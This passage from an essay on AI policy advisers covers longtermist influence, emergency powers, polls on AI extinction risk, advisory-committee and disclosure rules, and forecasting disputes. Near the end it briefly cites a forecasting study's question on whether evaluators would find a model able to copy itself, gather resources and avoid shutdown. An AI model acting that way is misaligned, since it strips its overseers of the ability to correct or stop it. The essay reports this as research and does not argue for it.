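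Cremer and Kemp give an example of the approach reaching government. Ord's *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe but offers little support for delaying or stopping its development. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, repeated this advice in a report for policymakers. They suspect that Ord and the think tank both assumed that technological progress can't be stopped. That criticism was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because some of the people most worried about AI now want a treaty to delay superintelligence.

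### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp most fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to escape normal oversight, a habit they call the "Stomp Reflex". Governments could use this threat to justify even more extreme measures than they took in response to past ones. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support mass surveillance. Because of the danger of nuclear war, the US president alone can order a nuclear attack.

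Bostrom wrote that if some future invention would destroy civilisation by default, preventing disaster might require everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, which "freedom officers" would monitor. It was a thought experiment, but he published it with a list of policy implications. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of each disaster. The link may not be causal, because badly run governments might be more likely both to use emergency powers and to handle disasters poorly.

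The American advisers with ties to effective altruism have produced nothing of this kind. President Biden's reporting rule did not let him stop a model's release. The closest American AI policy has come to a Stomp Reflex is the private letter that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it came from an administration that dismissed fears of extinction. Officials evidently don't need longtermism to act suddenly and in secret, though a belief that everyone might die would make such measures easier to defend.

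### Replies to the democratic objection

Defenders of the field argue that people with unusual values do more good by specialising, because each group then gets more of what it cares about. Longtermists are over-represented in the study of extinction because few other people want to work on it, and they are nearly absent from most other subjects. The argument works for research and for policies that place little burden on other people, but not for worldwide surveillance, which everyone would have to live under.

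Another reply is that elected politicians still make the decisions. Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and workers as well as catastrophic risks, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Voters had much less chance to influence the 2022 chip controls, which a few officials developed out of public view.

Some longtermists reply that ignoring future people is itself undemocratic, since they can't vote. This argument will persuade only people who already think future people deserve a share of political power, which is much of the disagreement between the two sides.

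The best reply is that almost any moral view counts the death of everyone as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp agree that there is a strong case for people with different values to care about extinction, but they object to treating the loss of a vast high-tech future as equally urgent. Shulman and Thornley's proposal that longtermists in politics keep to ordinary cost-benefit analysis would address much of this concern, because citizens would not need to share an adviser's ethics if her recommendations were worth their cost to people alive today.

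Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider proposals for reducing existential risk before governments adopt them, so that present citizens decide which risks they will bear. John and MacAskill, who are longtermists, also favour citizens' assemblies, but want them to represent future generations.

Cremer and Kemp expect such assemblies to be more accurate as well as fairer. They cite Hong and Page's work on diverse groups, which later critics found to hold only under restrictive conditions. *Assessing near-term accuracy* provides some evidence against their expectation: in the 2022 forecasting tournament, both specialists and superforecasters did substantially better on short-term questions than educated members of the public. The tournament did not test people who had heard evidence and deliberated together. Still, an assembly is probably better suited to deciding how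 much risk is acceptable than to estimating how large the risk is.

### What the public fears

It is easier to check whether advisers' fears are unusual than whether their ethics are. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans in Politico's poll of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Seventeen per cent called that outcome "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The combined share was 60 per cent among Trump's voters and 70 per cent among Kamala Harris's.

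Other pollsters found similar levels of worry. The table adds results from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), and *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (Reuters, 2023).

| Poll | Result |
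|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | 48 per cent would pause AI development; 31 per cent would continue it |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73 per cent are concerned that AI could threaten human survival; 86 per cent want independent safety standards even if they slow development |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64 per cent think AI is developing too fast; 8 per cent think it is too slow |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27 per cent think AI is likely to cause human extinction; 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues |
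| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 61 per cent think AI could threaten civilisation |

Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, just after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and while Trump was posting attacks on the idea. The news probably affected some answers, but it can't explain the similar result from 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The fear was about equally common in both groups when Biden's advisers were drafting his order, and has since become more partisan.

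Support for stopping AI depends on the choices pollsters offer. Nearly half of Politico's respondents preferred a pause to continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent of respondents chose to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

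Advisers who worry about AI are therefore not a fringe in seeing a danger. But Americans who see a risk of extinction may still reject longtermist priorities, because people have ordinary reasons not to want to die or lose their children. To find out whether they are longtermists, a pollster would have to offer a choice, such as between saving a million people now and slightly improving the odds for trillions who may live later. Cremer and Kemp cite some research on such questions, in which support for adding future lives depended on context and on how researchers framed the question.

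Many voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat it as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 voters for The Argument, an American magazine, 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely, but 25 per cent of the whole sample held that view and left AI out of their top two issues. Roughly one in 13 of the voters who expected extinction therefore ranked AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters in general. A longtermist with the same forecast would almost certainly rank AI first.

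The public's worries also differ from those of many AI safety researchers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. Officials who restrict chip exports to preserve an American lead therefore have less public support for their aim than officials who want to keep AI under control.

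### Who sits at the table

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up, or in effect runs, to get collective advice. Their membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". They must also publish a charter, announce their meetings, and in most cases let the public attend and read their papers.

A court used the Federal Advisory Committee Act to open the meetings of Eric Schmidt's AI commission, but the lawsuit did not change who sat on the commission. The act's balance rule is its weakest part, because Congress never defined which points of view count or how many seats each should have. Some federal courts have refused to enforce the rule for that reason. President Trump's science council, which includes Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, is the kind of body the act was meant for.

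The act does not cover most of the advisers whose influence has caused controversy. It does not apply to Congress, which excludes the fellows in Senate offices. Nor does it apply to committees made up entirely of federal employees, or to one expert giving an individual opinion. It probably would not have covered RAND's help with Biden's executive order either, since the White House neither created RAND nor runs it. The CIA is exempt, and Congress has let the homeland security secretary exempt advisory committees. Biden's order used that provision to create a board on AI safety and security.

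Officials could widen the act to cover any outside group that supplies draft policy text. They would have to publish the drafts, so outsiders could see how much of one organisation's wording remained in the final policy. This would cause delays, and some experts would stop putting frank advice in writing.

### Who pays

Disclosure rules are easier to extend to individuals. When someone outside the government pays a Senate fellow, Senate rules already require the fellow's supervisor to report the payer and the amount. In the executive branch, conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. A researcher on loan from a university that still employs her therefore generally can't work on matters that affect the university's finances.

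These rules mostly require disclosure of only the immediate payer, such as Horizon or a university, so the forms needn't name the donor behind it. A better rule would require fellows, seconded staff and think tanks that submit draft policy to name any donor who supplied more than, say, a tenth of their funding, even through another organisation. They would also have to disclose whether that donor held shares in a company the policy affects. Officials could then learn about a funding tie before taking the advice, rather than from the press years later.

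Officials would learn nothing from such a rule about unpaid advisers, or about beliefs an adviser held before anyone funded her. The rule may also help less than people expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount their advice enough to make up for it. Officials with other sources of advice may cope better than volunteers who depended on one person, but they still need a second opinion even when they know who funds an adviser.

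### How advisers write

Rules can also apply to the advice itself. After American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a reform law that led to common standards for analysis. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and say what new information would change their conclusions.

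These standards bind intelligence analysts, but the White House could ask the same of think tanks and its own staff. Someone writing a paper on chip controls would have to say that their forecast depended on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and explain what would happen without it. A RAND researcher who recommended preparing for superintelligence would have to say how the advice would change if AI progress levelled off.

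The directive works less well for unlikely disasters. In its fixed vocabulary, "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent. The specialists' median estimate in the 2022 tournament for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, so an analyst would have to write that there was almost no chance of it. Yet a 3 per cent chance of killing 330 million Americans means about 10 million expected deaths. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is below the bottom of the scale. An official would need the numbers and the reasons behind them to understand how the two groups disagreed.

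Giving a single probability can also mislead. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. CSET suggests reporting both figures, calling the lower one "belief" and the higher one "plausibility".

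The $50 billion measure against a rival's lasting dominance broke even at a 5 per cent chance. If the evidence supported at least 1 per cent and did not rule out 10, the measure would be wasteful at 1 per cent but worthwhile at 10. Given both figures, the official would know that she was choosing how cautious to be, which she would not have seen from a single estimate of 4 or 6 per cent. However, she can't detect an assumption that everyone shares from two figures, and an analyst can meet any writing standard by listing alternatives that are easy to dismiss.

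### Competing teams

A government can look for shared assumptions by giving the same evidence to people who don't hold them. The CIA tried this in 1976, when critics thought it was underrating Soviet military plans. Its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders examine the intelligence behind its estimates. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, worked under Richard Pipes, a historian at Harvard. Its members were already more pessimistic about Soviet intentions than the agency was.

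Team B, a panel of outsiders, accused CIA analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The criticism was reasonable, and the agency had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. But the panel made its own assumptions. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. When its members found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without sound, they suggested that Moscow might have deployed one anyway. A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 complained that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

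An official who asked accelerationists to check the work of AI safety researchers could repeat the mistake made with Team B. She would get a good list of the researchers' weak points, but the second set of conclusions would also come from people who had already made up their minds. It would help to add a team with no strong prior view and to make every team give dated predictions. A count of bombers would have exposed one of Team B's errors within eight years.

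The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more cooperative method in its 2023 project, but worried participants still put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 20 per cent and sceptical ones at 0.12 per cent. The project defined existential catastrophe strictly, as human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy to a tiny fraction of today's for at least a million years.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the search for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of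 only about 5 per cent.

A small figure was partly to be expected, because a careful forecaster's estimate already averages what she would believe after each possible answer, so she can't predict which way a question will move her. A particular answer could still change her estimate a lot. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant starts at 25 per cent. One answer, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance of being right, would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and the other would raise it to 29.7 per cent.

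The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about progress in aligning AI with human aims. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI that harmfully seeks power, and the sceptics gave more weight to real demonstrations than to theory. The hacks of 2026 are much closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, though breaking into a company does not meet METR's test. An official who funded research on only one group's questions would probably not persuade the other group.

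Most of this disagreement is about facts, not values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and also found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. A citizens' assembly could not settle such differences by voting.

It is also not unusual for opponents to leave a joint project unconvinced. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said that no one's had, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Effort in the 2023 project was also uneven, with the typical sceptic spending 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 31, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial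 collaboration on AI risk*. A government that copied the project would get a list of things to watch for, in terms that both sides had accepted, but it should not expect consensus.

### Screening advisers by belief

Excluding people with the suspect worldview would be quicker than these measures. The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism encouraged such exclusion, and Forlini reported fears that the attacks could break up the emerging cross-party agreement on AI rules.

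An official who wanted to screen advisers would first have to decide what to screen for. If she excluded effective altruists, she would lose people who joined the movement because of global poverty and keep outsiders with identical views on AI. If she excluded everyone who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, she would rule out most of the country, including 60 per cent of Trump's voters. A test for longtermist ethics would best address Cremer and Kemp's concern, but it would have made little difference to the chip controls or the 2023 order, because their public justifications did not depend on the far future.

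Any such test would also teach advisers to hide what they think, which would defeat the purpose of disclosure. It would narrow the advice too, because the people left would be more likely to share the opposite assumption, that AI will stay manageable, and none of them would have a reason to question it. Cremer and Kemp, who don't ask for exclusion, want the field to add people with other values and methods and to be open about its assumptions.

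To balance a panel, officials do need to know what its members believe. They could ask all candidates, whatever their background, when they expect AI to outperform people at most work, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what evidence would change their minds. They could then choose people with a range of answers and publish those answers with the panel's advice. Someone would still have to decide how wide the range should be. Few officials would give a seat to someone who was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, though about one American in six told Politico's pollsters they held that view.
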